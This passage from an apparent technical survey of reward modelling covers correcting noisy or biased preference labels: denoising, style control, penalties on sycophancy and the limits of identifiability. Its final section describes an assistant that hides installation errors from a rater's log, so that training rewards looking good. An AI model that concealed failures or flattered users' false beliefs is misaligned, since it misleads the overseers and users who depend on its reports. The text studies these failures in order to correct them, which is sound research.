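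A committee has a better chance of catching raters' misconceptions than methods that rely only on the model in training, because its members learned from other data. However, its members may share errors with the raters and with each other. If all eight favoured agreement with a mistaken user, as the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often did, the method would flip a correct label. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer way to use the votes, by asking annotators to recheck any label that every model votes against. Cleaning methods have multiplied since then, and *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares 13 of them.

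### Denoising against structured errors

Most of the tests above used random flips. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a denoising method for simulated control tasks, on the feature-dependent noise described earlier. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps the labels close to it, and flips those furthest from it. They corrupted 10–40% of the labels and trained simulated robots to walk or run. The table shows the average final return with 30% of labels wrong, where higher is better.

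| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar recordings | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Large difference in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar recordings with nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

RIME usually did worse with structured noise than with uniform noise. Across the three tasks and eight kinds of structured noise, its returns were lower than with uniform noise in 20 of 24 cases when 10% of labels were wrong, and in 16 of 24 when 40% were. Each return is an average of only five runs, which often differed by more than 100 points, so individual comparisons are unreliable.

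The main exception is Walker, where most kinds of structured noise in the table were easier to handle. Li and colleagues suggest that mistakes about similar recordings do little harm because the recordings deserve similar rewards anyway. An extreme example is CartPole, a pole-balancing task, where a small vision-language model labelled 46% of the pairs wrongly, mostly by confusing near-identical images. The return was −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. But with a larger model that got only 7% of labels wrong, the return was −158, compared with −22 for uniform flips. Structured errors can therefore do less or more harm than uniform flips, depending on how much the mislabelled pairs matter to the task.

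Adversarial noise is the closest of these to a shared misconception. It flips labels where the wrong choice best matches the reward model's current prediction, so that RIME is unlikely to flag them. On Quadruped, this cut the return from 313 to 85. On Walker, it did less damage than uniform noise, so errors designed to evade a denoising method don't always defeat it.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no denoising step. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, and they conclude that methods without denoising can do better in most settings. This is weaker evidence against RIME than it seems, because four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. RIME came first more often than that baseline on Walker and Quadruped, and much less often on HalfCheetah. Among the other three methods,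 SURF often did worst on HalfCheetah. It creates extra labels from its own reward model's predictions, which probably multiplies any mistakes that model has already learned.

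## Removing the pull of a named feature

A flip rate measures only how often raters are wrong. If the trainer can also name what misled them, such as length, a confident tone, jargon or agreement with the user, the trainer can leave the labels unchanged and remove that feature's effect on the score. In the bias-term model, raters choose as if each answer scored $r + wf$, and the trainer wants only $r$. Subtracting $wf$ with a large enough $w$ can put the true answer ahead even where most raters chose the false one, which no correction with a single flip rate below one half can do.

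### Fitting the feature and dropping it

The best-known example comes from ranking models, not training them. Chatbot Arena estimates a Bradley–Terry score for each model from users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, added style to that calculation:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\big), \qquad z \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

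Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, $f$ counts a style feature in each answer, and $\gamma$ is the fitted pull of that feature. Dividing by the sum gives a 20-token difference more weight when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. After fitting, LMSYS ranks the models by $s$ alone and ignores $\gamma$.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale wins about 56% of the time. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS removed the effect of style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The coefficients depend on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

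An answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate useful explanation from padding. It adds that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

Tone is even harder to correct for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and tone, with a language model rating tone on five levels. Neutral answers lost to very positive ones 64% of the time and to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the very negative answers likely won because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. Those voters got what they asked for, so it would be a mistake to treat their preference as a bias.

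Even the rule that length isn't quality depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary formula the default for its search ranking, because style had different effects there. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control.

Using the method in training raises a further problem because a reward model processes the whole answer and can work out its length, whereas a leaderboard gives each model only one score. If $r$ gains one point per 100 words and $w$ loses the same amount, every prediction stays the same, so dropping $wf$ may leave much of the bias inside $r$. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one remedy, ODIN, which trains separate quality and length components and discards the length component before training the language model.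 A cruder remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 points per character as a baseline, so an answer 500 characters longer must score half a point higher before the penalty to tie.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

The trainer can also add examples in which the feature doesn't pay. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy:

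1. Find training pairs in which neither answer shows the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, for instance by filling the answer with jargon.
3. Label the original chosen answer as better than the rewritten one.
4. Fine-tune the reward model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

The result was tested on pairs that differ mainly in the named feature. Miscalibration is the share of those pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the human majority. The skew difference is the gap between how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature and how often people do.

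| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration, average of five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Skew difference, average of five features | 20.5% | 10.0% |
| Miscalibration, list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Miscalibration, sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

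The mismatch on sycophancy got worse because the reward models already chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs lowered that rate further. The training pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, which trains the model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Pairs that differ only in the feature, with the answer containing it winning half the time, would train the model to ignore it.

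The method also relies on the original labels being correct. On the misconception pairs in the made-up set, the rejected answer is the true one 70% of the time. Making it wordier and rejecting it again repeats the raters' mistake. These tests use human preference as the standard, so they show that counterfactual pairs can remove biases that a reward model added to its raters' preferences, but can't show that the pairs remove a bias the raters themselves have.

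### Deriving a penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. As before, $A = 1$ for such answers and $A = 0$ for corrections. They choose $\lambda$ so that training can't make the model endorse the belief more often than it did at the start:

$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) \le P_{\text{before}}(A=1)$$

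Many models satisfy this constraint, including one that refuses to answer anything. Shapira and colleagues pick the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty follows in four steps. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections.

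1. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by $m_1/m_0$. If this ratio is at most 1, the constraint already holds and no penalty is needed.
2. Otherwise, the closest permitted model moves just enough probability from endorsements to corrections to restore the original odds. Within each group it keeps the answers' relative probabilities, because changing those would add distance without reducing endorsement.
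3. Subtracting $\lambda$ from every endorsing answer's reward has exactly this effect. It multiplies each of their weights by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ and leaves the ratios within the group alone.
4. The original odds return when $(m_1/m_0)\,e^{-\lambda/\beta} = 1$, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The corrected reward is $r - \lambda A$ on prompts with a false premise and plain $r$ everywhere else.

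Suppose the starting model endorses a myth 20% of the time. Half of the endorsing answers score 2 points, while the other half and all the corrections score 0. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is about 4.2 and $m_0$ is 1, so training raises endorsement to 51%, and a penalty of 1.43 points brings it back to 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises endorsement to 87%, and the penalty needed is 1.66 points. The average reward gap is 1 point in both cases, but a penalty of that size would be too small because training favours the highest-scoring answers.

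The penalty stops training from making false answers more common, but it doesn't make the model truthful. On the misconception pairs in the made-up set, ordinary training with $\beta = 1$ raises false answers from 30% to 50%. If the false answer is the one that agrees with the user, the formula gives a penalty of 0.85 points, which returns the rate to 30%.

Computing a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also give a single penalty that satisfies the constraint on average over false-premise prompts. They derived both versions mathematically but did not train a model with either. They also warn that any practical agreement detector will make mistakes, especially when the user only hints at a belief, and that a model in training may learn to exploit those mistakes.

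### An earlier test with a probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a penalty of this general kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, to give each answer a sycophancy score $S$. They then replaced the original reward $r$ with $r - \lambda S$, choosing $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as $r$.

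The test asked for feedback on 300 poems, with some prompts in which the user liked the poem and others in which the user disliked it. The positivity gap is how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-$N$ sampling with up to 32 comments per prompt. Under the plain reward from UltraRM, an open reward model, the gap grew as they sampled more comments, but with the penalty it shrank. Under a second reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank even without the penalty, and it shrank faster with the penalty.

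Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a single global penalty. The experiment supports the general idea, but $\lambda$ came from a rule of thumb rather than from their constraint, and the experiment selected among finished answers without training the language model. Poems also have no answer key, so less flattery doesn't show that the model became more truthful.

Papadatos and Freedman's first training examples for the probe were matters of opinion, and they labelled agreement as sycophantic. A probe trained on these alone learned to penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. To separate sycophancy from agreement, they needed examples with correct answers, so they added film reviews whose sentiment was known and labelled an answer sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong.

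### When the user is right

Suppose that in the made-up set of 1,000 pairs, the user states the true answer in the 800 easy prompts and the myth in the other 200. The agreeing answer then wins 86% of all comparisons, and a trainer who fits only a bias term for agreement gets a $w$ of about 1.82 points. Most of that comes from raters preferring correct answers, which are also the agreeing answers in the easy prompts.

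The table compares a blanket penalty on agreement with one restricted to prompts where the user is wrong, again with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that is wrong 30% of the time. Reducing false answers on the misconception pairs to 5% requires a penalty of 3.04.

| Penalty on agreement | False answers, user wrong | False answers, user right (blanket) | All prompts, blanket | All prompts, restricted |
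|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 10% | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| 1.82 | 14% | 23% | 20.9% | 6.4% |
| 3.04 | 5% | 50% | 40.9% | 4.5% |

Every blanket penalty in the table makes the model less truthful overall, while the restricted penalty makes it more truthful in every case. With the largest blanket penalty, the model disagrees with correct users half the time.

A blanket penalty would be right only if raters added the same 3.04 points to agreement on every prompt. Subtracting 3.04 everywhere would then restore the preferences they would otherwise have. But in that case, they would have chosen the true answer on the easy pairs more than 99% of the time, not 90%. In the made-up set, raters prefer the myth because they believe it, so the easy pairs have no bonus to remove. The earlier test, which asks each question once with the user right and once with the user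 wrong, would show which situation applies.

Experiments on finished models have found a similar drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models change their answer when a user, or a source described as reliable, suggests a different one. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time against 78%, but it also adopted the reliable source's suggestion far less often, 27% of the time against 98%.

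Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then tried prompts that discourage sycophancy and, on open models, steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Both lowered acceptance of the reliable source along with acceptance of the user, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones). *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a particularly poor result from steering. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed with false claims only 5% of the time before steering, yet steering cut its agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30%. None of these interventions is a reward penalty, so the size of this side effect may differ in training.

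A model can learn to resist users' false suggestions and still accept most correct ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with the user now tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method, SMART, accepted 65–80% of these correct suggestions, depending on the model, and also resisted false ones well.

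### What the trainer has to know

Agreement differs from the other features because a writer can't change it without changing the content. An editor can cut an answer's length in half, remove the jargon or soften the tone without changing its claim, but an answer that stops agreeing that muscle turns into fat makes a different claim.

| Feature | How to measure it | Knowledge needed to remove its pull |
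|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting | Count tokens or list items | That more isn't better in itself for this kind of task |
| Jargon | A language model or a word list | What the reader is likely to understand |
| Confident tone | A language model | Whether tone should count at all, and if so, how sure the answer ought to be |
| Agreement with the user | A language model that reads the prompt and the answer | Whether this user is right about this claim |

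For the first three rows, the trainer can set one general policy for each kind of task, but the last row requires knowing who is right in every prompt. Some of what raters like about agreeable answers is their tone, though, and a trainer can reduce praise or reassurance without knowing who is right.

Preference data can't supply the policy either. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in HH-RLHF on 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature adds to a reward model's score. They called two features targets, which the trainer wants to reward, and the other 17 spoilers, which the model learns to reward by accident. After training on this data, other things being equal, a harmless answer scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and a helpful answer scored 1.08 more than an unhelpful one. Eloquence added 0.81 points and refusing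 a request added 0.61.

A trainer can't tell from those numbers that eloquence is an accident and helpfulness is a goal. Revel and colleagues chose the spoilers by trial and error and by reading examples, and they acknowledge having no systematic way to identify them. Their two targets are helpfulness and harmlessness, so honesty falls among the spoilers. An honest answer scored 0.17 points less than a dishonest one. A trainer who wants a truthful model would make honesty a target and try to raise that number, while a trainer who used the same preference pairs but neutralized every spoiler would set it to zero.

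## What must be known before a correction can work

Every correction so far has relied on information that the labels don't contain, such as a flip rate, a model that already ranks answers well, or a judgment about whether the user is right. Better algorithms can't remove this dependence, because raters who are mostly mistaken can produce exactly the same votes as raters who are mostly right.

### Three explanations for the same votes

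When many raters see one misconception pair from the made-up set, such as the two replies about muscle turning into fat, about 70% choose the myth and 30% choose the correction. Let $p$ be the share of informed raters who would choose the correction, $\varepsilon$ the flip rate and $q$ the share of actual raters who choose the correction. The flip formula is again $q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$, and at least three explanations fit it when $q$ is about 0.3.

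| Explanation | $p$ | $\varepsilon$ | Predicted $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread mistake: the correction is better, and 70% of labels are wrong | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 |
| Difference in taste: informed raters would split 30–70, and no label is wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.30 |
| Correct majority: the other reply is better, and 30% of labels are wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

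The trainer has one equation and two unknowns, $p$ and the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Any $p$ up to 0.3 or from 0.7 upwards fits the votes for some value of $\varepsilon$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves $q$ unchanged, so the same votes could come from a widespread mistake or a correct majority, which call for opposite corrections.

Statisticians call unknown quantities identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the observations. Here $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are not identifiable, and more votes don't change that. More votes only reduce the margin of error on $q$, from about 6 points with 200 raters to about 0.6 points with 20,000. Even if the trainer knew that $q$ was exactly 0.30, all three explanations would still fit.

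The ambiguity grows if the flip rate can depend on which answer is better. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of the observed labels for an item are positive. This could mean that the clean label is certainly positive and 30% of labels are flipped, or that it is positive with probability 70% and flips affect 10% of positive labels and 23.3% of negative ones. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) makes the general point that noisy labels alone can't determine flip rates that vary with content. A method that estimates such rates has to add an assumption. In FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues assume that the rates depend on measurable features of the pair.

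### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The easiest assumption to make is that the flip rate is below one half on every pair. It rules out one explanation in each mirror-image pair. For the muscle question, it leaves every $p$ from 0 to 0.3, so the trainer concludes that informed raters would also prefer the myth and is unsure only by how much. But the correct explanation is that the mistake is widespread, and the assumption excludes it.

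A trainer can also use anchor points, which are cases whose clean label is certain. If every informed rater would choose the same answer, then $p = 1$ and $q = 1-\varepsilon$, so the share of raters who choose the other answer is the flip rate. The easy pairs in the made-up set are anchor points, and their flip rate is 10%. That rate is right for other easy pairs, but the rate on the misconception pairs is 70%. A trainer who applies a rate measured on anchor points to other kinds of pairs is assuming that the noise is the same there.

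Finding anchor points can also go wrong. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* starts from the examples whose noisy labels a model predicts most confidently, then adjusts the estimated flip rates during training. If 95% of raters believe some myth, this procedure could pick the myth as an anchor point. In the paper's five-class example, changing the table of flip rates by about 2% is enough to move an item into the wrong class.

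Even correct anchor points aren't enough when the noise depends on content. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove this with an example that has only three inputs. Here is a version with preference pairs:

1. Two of the pairs are anchor points, one for each possible label.
2. On the remaining pair, informed raters prefer the first answer by two to one in one possible world, and the second answer by two to one in another.
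3. In each world, a quarter of the labels that should favour the more popular answer are flipped. That lowers its share from 67% to 50%.
4. The labels look the same in both worlds, so the trainer can only guess which answer is better.

No flip rate in this example exceeds 25%, so having rates below one half protects the majority only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Im and Grigas show that every method has an average excess error of at least $\rho/16$ on some problem of this kind, where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates. Here $\rho = 0.5$, so this lower bound is about 3%, however many noisy labels the trainer collects.

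A trainer can measure raters' errors directly with a small trusted set, in which an expert labels some of the pairs and the trainer compares those labels with the raters'. *Instant* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a model's own guesses in semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no label. It compares the guesses with the known labels, fits error rates that vary with content, and applies those rates to the remaining examples. The approach works if the errors follow the same pattern in the checked examples as in the rest.

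To correct for a misconception among raters, the trusted set has to include enough pairs that involve it. If an expert checks 50 pairs drawn at random from the 1,000, only about 10 will involve the misconception, and the margin of error on the 70% flip rate for those pairs will be about 28 points. That is too wide to show that the majority was wrong, so the trainer has to suspect these pairs in advance and check more of them, as in the earlier test with known answers.

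### Three labels per pair

Collecting several labels for each pair may remove the need for experts. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to determine the flip rates, provided that raters make errors independently and at the same rates, and that their labels carry some information.

The trainer needs three labels per pair because there are three unknowns: how often the first answer is better, how often raters err when it is better, and how often they err when it isn't. One label per pair gives only one number, the share of votes for the first answer. With two labels, the trainer can count the pairs with zero, one or two such votes, but this gives only two independent numbers because the three shares add up to 1. Three labels give three independent numbers. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) states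 the general rule that, with $C$ possible labels, each item must be labeled at least $2C-1$ times.

On the misconception pairs, all three raters agree $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 37\%$ of the time, compared with 25% if they had tossed coins. From this, the method lets the trainer work out that each rater sides with one particular answer 70% of the time. But raters who were right 70% of the time would agree just as often. Liu and colleagues' theorem holds only "up to label permutation", so the trainer can't tell from the data which of the two groups of pairs has the true answer first. Nguyen and colleagues note that an added constraint can settle which group is which. The natural constraint is that raters are usually right, but that gives the wrong answer here because each rater is wrong about these pairs 70% of the time.

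The theorem also assumes that each pair has one clean label, which all the raters are trying to report. This suits factual questions but not questions of taste, where each rater may have a different clean label. Three people from a population split 70–30 in taste agree as often as three people who each err 30% of the time, so extra labels can't rule out a difference in taste either.

Shared errors cause a further problem when the trainer pools different kinds of pairs. In the made-up set of 1,000, each rater is wrong 22% of the time. If errors were independent across the whole set, two raters would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs. The actual share is

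$$0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.7^2 = 10.6\%,$$

because the misconception pairs mislead both raters. A trainer who asked three raters about every pair would see them all agree on about 66% of pairs. Assuming independent errors at a single rate, the trainer would estimate that rate at 13% instead of 22%. The method mistakes shared errors for accuracy.

To save money, some methods borrow the extra labels from similar items. Nguyen and colleagues generate them from an item's nearest neighbours, assuming that people label similar items similarly. Liu and colleagues cite evidence from image classification that an item and its two nearest neighbours share a true label more than 99% of the time with features learned from clean labels, and about 80% of the time with features learned from noisy labels. The nearest neighbours of the muscle question are probably other questions about muscle and fat.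 Their labels would come from people with the same misconception, so borrowing them would add no independent evidence.

AI judges don't solve this problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes on preference pairs. They convert the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

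$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The errors of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing frontier and open-weight models gave the most independent evidence. However, when a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

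Ignoring these dependencies can reverse a conclusion. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share mistakes. A method that accounts for how each annotator behaves individually, but assumes that they err independently, picks the opposite label from the correct calculation. Measuring the dependence requires trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues use reference answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses correct labels for 1,000 items to compare real majority votes with simulated votes by independent judges.

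Independence wouldn't make voting work on the misconception pairs anyway. The error rate given earlier for a majority of three raters already assumes that they err independently:

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 78\%.$$

If each rater is independently wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 84% of the time with five raters and 92% with eleven. Adding raters helps only when each one is right more than half the time.

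### How much the labels can teach

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, work out how well any method can do with noisy labels alone. They start by measuring how much of the clean preference survives in the noisy labels for a given item, which they call the relative signal strength. For two possible labels it is

$$M = \max\left\{\frac{q-\tfrac12}{p-\tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

When errors are equally likely in both directions and the flip rate is below one half, the signal strength equals $1-2\varepsilon$, the factor by which flips shrink the majority's lead. On the easy pairs, $p = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, so the signal strength is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. On the misconception pairs, $q = 0.3$ and the ratio is −0.4, so the signal strength is 0. It is also 0 on any other pair where the noisy and informed majorities disagree, whether 51% or 99% of raters are wrong.

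Let $m$ be the largest share of items on which the signal strength may be $\kappa$ or less, and let $K$ be the number of possible labels. With unlimited noisy data, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee lies between

$$\left(1-\frac1K\right)m \quad\text{and}\quad m.$$

This is error beyond what a perfectly informed classifier would make. Limited data adds another term, which is proportional to $1/\kappa$ and shrinks as the data grow. In the made-up set, $m = 0.2$ and $K = 2$, so the error that no amount of data can remove is between 10% and 20%.

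The gap between the two limits comes from knowing where the labels are unreliable. A trainer who knows only which 200 pairs are unreliable can toss a coin on each and get about 100 wrong, while one who doesn't know follows the majority everywhere and gets all 200 wrong.

The upper limit comes from a method that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore call ignoring the noise "nearly minimax optimal", meaning that no other method has a much better worst case, and Im and Grigas reach a similar conclusion. If a method overrules the majority on some pairs, the same labels could also have arisen where the majority was right, and the method does worse in that case. The two limits are close together when there are many possible labels, but with only two they differ by a factor of two, which is the difference between 100 and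 200 mistakes in the example.

Zhu and colleagues' limit applies only to learning from noisy labels "without additional assumptions", so it doesn't show that a correction based on outside knowledge will fail. The worst case includes every world that fits the labels, even one in which muscle does turn into fat, but a trainer with a physiology textbook can rule that world out.

In practice, majorities can be wrong less often than in the worst case. CIFAR-10N is a set of small photographs labeled by ordinary people, and 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the signal strength is zero for at most about 4% of the images. They ignored the noise, trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained image model, and reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the best specialized method. Evidently, most errors in this dataset are scattered, and the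 majority is wrong on few images.

The theory also assumes a classifier too simple to memorize the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks trained directly on noisy labels often do worse than specialized methods, so they trained only a simple classifier on fixed features. This weakness of large networks is compatible with the gains that noise-robust losses showed on random flips.

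### Separating mistakes from preferences

The problem arises more generally when researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. In an essay on the "easy goal inference problem", Paul Christiano imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. Even this researcher would need a theory of which actions are mistakes to infer what the person wants.

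Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models, doesn't help with this, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of those mistakes so that it can leave them out, and so the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Likewise, a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will give the muscle myth a 70% chance of winning, and making the prediction more accurate won't show that the myth is false.

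Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. Correcting misclicks is a narrow task in this sense, unlike correcting misconceptions.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the difficulty as a theorem. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $h$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $h(R)$.

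1. Any reward function fits any behaviour. The observer only has to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question.
2. Every explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. Define a reversed planner by $h^-(R) = h(-R)$. Then $h^-(-R) = h(R)$, so someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards.
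3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. The opposite explanation is about as simple as the original, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed.

The reversed planner corresponds to the mirror image of a flip rate. The absurdly simple explanation corresponds to a difference in taste with no wrong labels, which is the assumption behind training without correction. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of human biases is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Their result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

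People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer people's preferences.

For factual questions, one such assumption is that the clean label is the choice an informed rater would make, and it provides most of what the correction needs. No dataset can justify this assumption, but a trainer who adopts it can settle the muscle question with a textbook, without a general theory of human values. Preference pairs about facts are therefore an easier case than Christiano's city or company.

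The assumption also suggests an experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet while holding a strong hand. She may want to win and be relying on her cards, or want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confident manner. The call fits both explanations, but watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would distinguish them. A trainer can likewise show raters the evidence about muscle and fat and see which of them change their choices.

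*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) also favours active tests. It finds that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled version of it, so passive observation can't tell them apart. But an active test also requires someone who knows enough to supply correct evidence, since raters might also switch after reading a persuasive argument for the myth.

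### Knowing where raters go wrong

A correction can work even if the trainer doesn't know the true answer to every pair. The next table compares four levels of knowledge about the 200 misconception pairs, assuming that the reward model fits each group of pairs separately. As before, the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time and $\beta = 1$.

| What the trainer knows about the misconception pairs | What the trainer does | Pairs ranked wrongly, of 1,000 | False answers after training, all prompts |
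|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uses all labels as they are | 200 | 13.6% |
| Which pairs have unreliable labels | Drops those labels | About 100, by guessing | 9.6% |
| Which pairs most raters get wrong | Reverses those labels | 0 | 6.7% |
| The true answer to each pair | Replaces those labels | 0 | 3.6% |

Simply dropping the labels prevents much of the damage, because the model's error rate on those prompts stays at its original 30% instead of rising to 50%. Low agreement between raters can sometimes identify these pairs without an expert, though not when nearly everyone believes the myth.

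Before reversing the labels, the trainer must know that most raters are wrong about the topic. An expert could establish this by checking 50 of the 200 pairs, and the trainer could then reverse the other 150 without knowing the correct answer for each pair. If the trainer also used the measured 70% flip rate in the loss, the result would approach the 3.6% in the last row. Methods that model raters' beliefs, or that train a strong model on a weaker one's labels, are meant to need even less expert help.

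This saving depends on recognizing which pairs belong together. A 70% error rate in a group of 200 pairs could mean that 70% of raters are wrong on each pair, or that all raters are wrong on 140 pairs and right on the other 60. With one label per pair, the data would look the same. In the second case, reversing every label would correct 140 pairs and spoil 60. Having several raters label each pair would reveal this case, since they would agree on every pair instead of splitting. The trainer would then need an expert, or some feature that separates the pairs raters get wrong from those they get right, to decide which labels to reverse.

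## Correcting without knowing the right answers

The trainer can reverse the labels on the misconception pairs only after an expert shows that most raters are wrong about them. Researchers try to rely less on the expert in two ways. One is to model what raters saw and believed, so that the trainer can reinterpret their choices. The other is to use what the language model learned in pretraining to override labels that conflict with it.

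### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who err because they lack information, not because they judge poorly. In their example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can discard error messages before they reach the log, so a rater who finds no message has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one.

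Let $s$ be what happened, $o(s)$ what the rater saw of it, and $G(s)$ how good it was by the rater's own standards. The rater's belief $B(s'\mid o)$ is the probability they give to events $s'$ after seeing $o$. The rater then scores the outcome as

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

and compares two such scores in the usual Bradley–Terry way. Training that treats $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ as if it were $G$ teaches the assistant to maximize how good its work looks.

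Suppose that leaving the software uninstalled is worth 0 points, a failed installation with an error message is worth −2, and a failed installation with the message hidden is worth −3, because the user has to find the fault. If the rater thinks an empty log has only a 10% chance of hiding a failure, its expected score is −0.3, so the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one. The rater would prefer the log with the error message only if they thought a hidden failure was more than two thirds likely.

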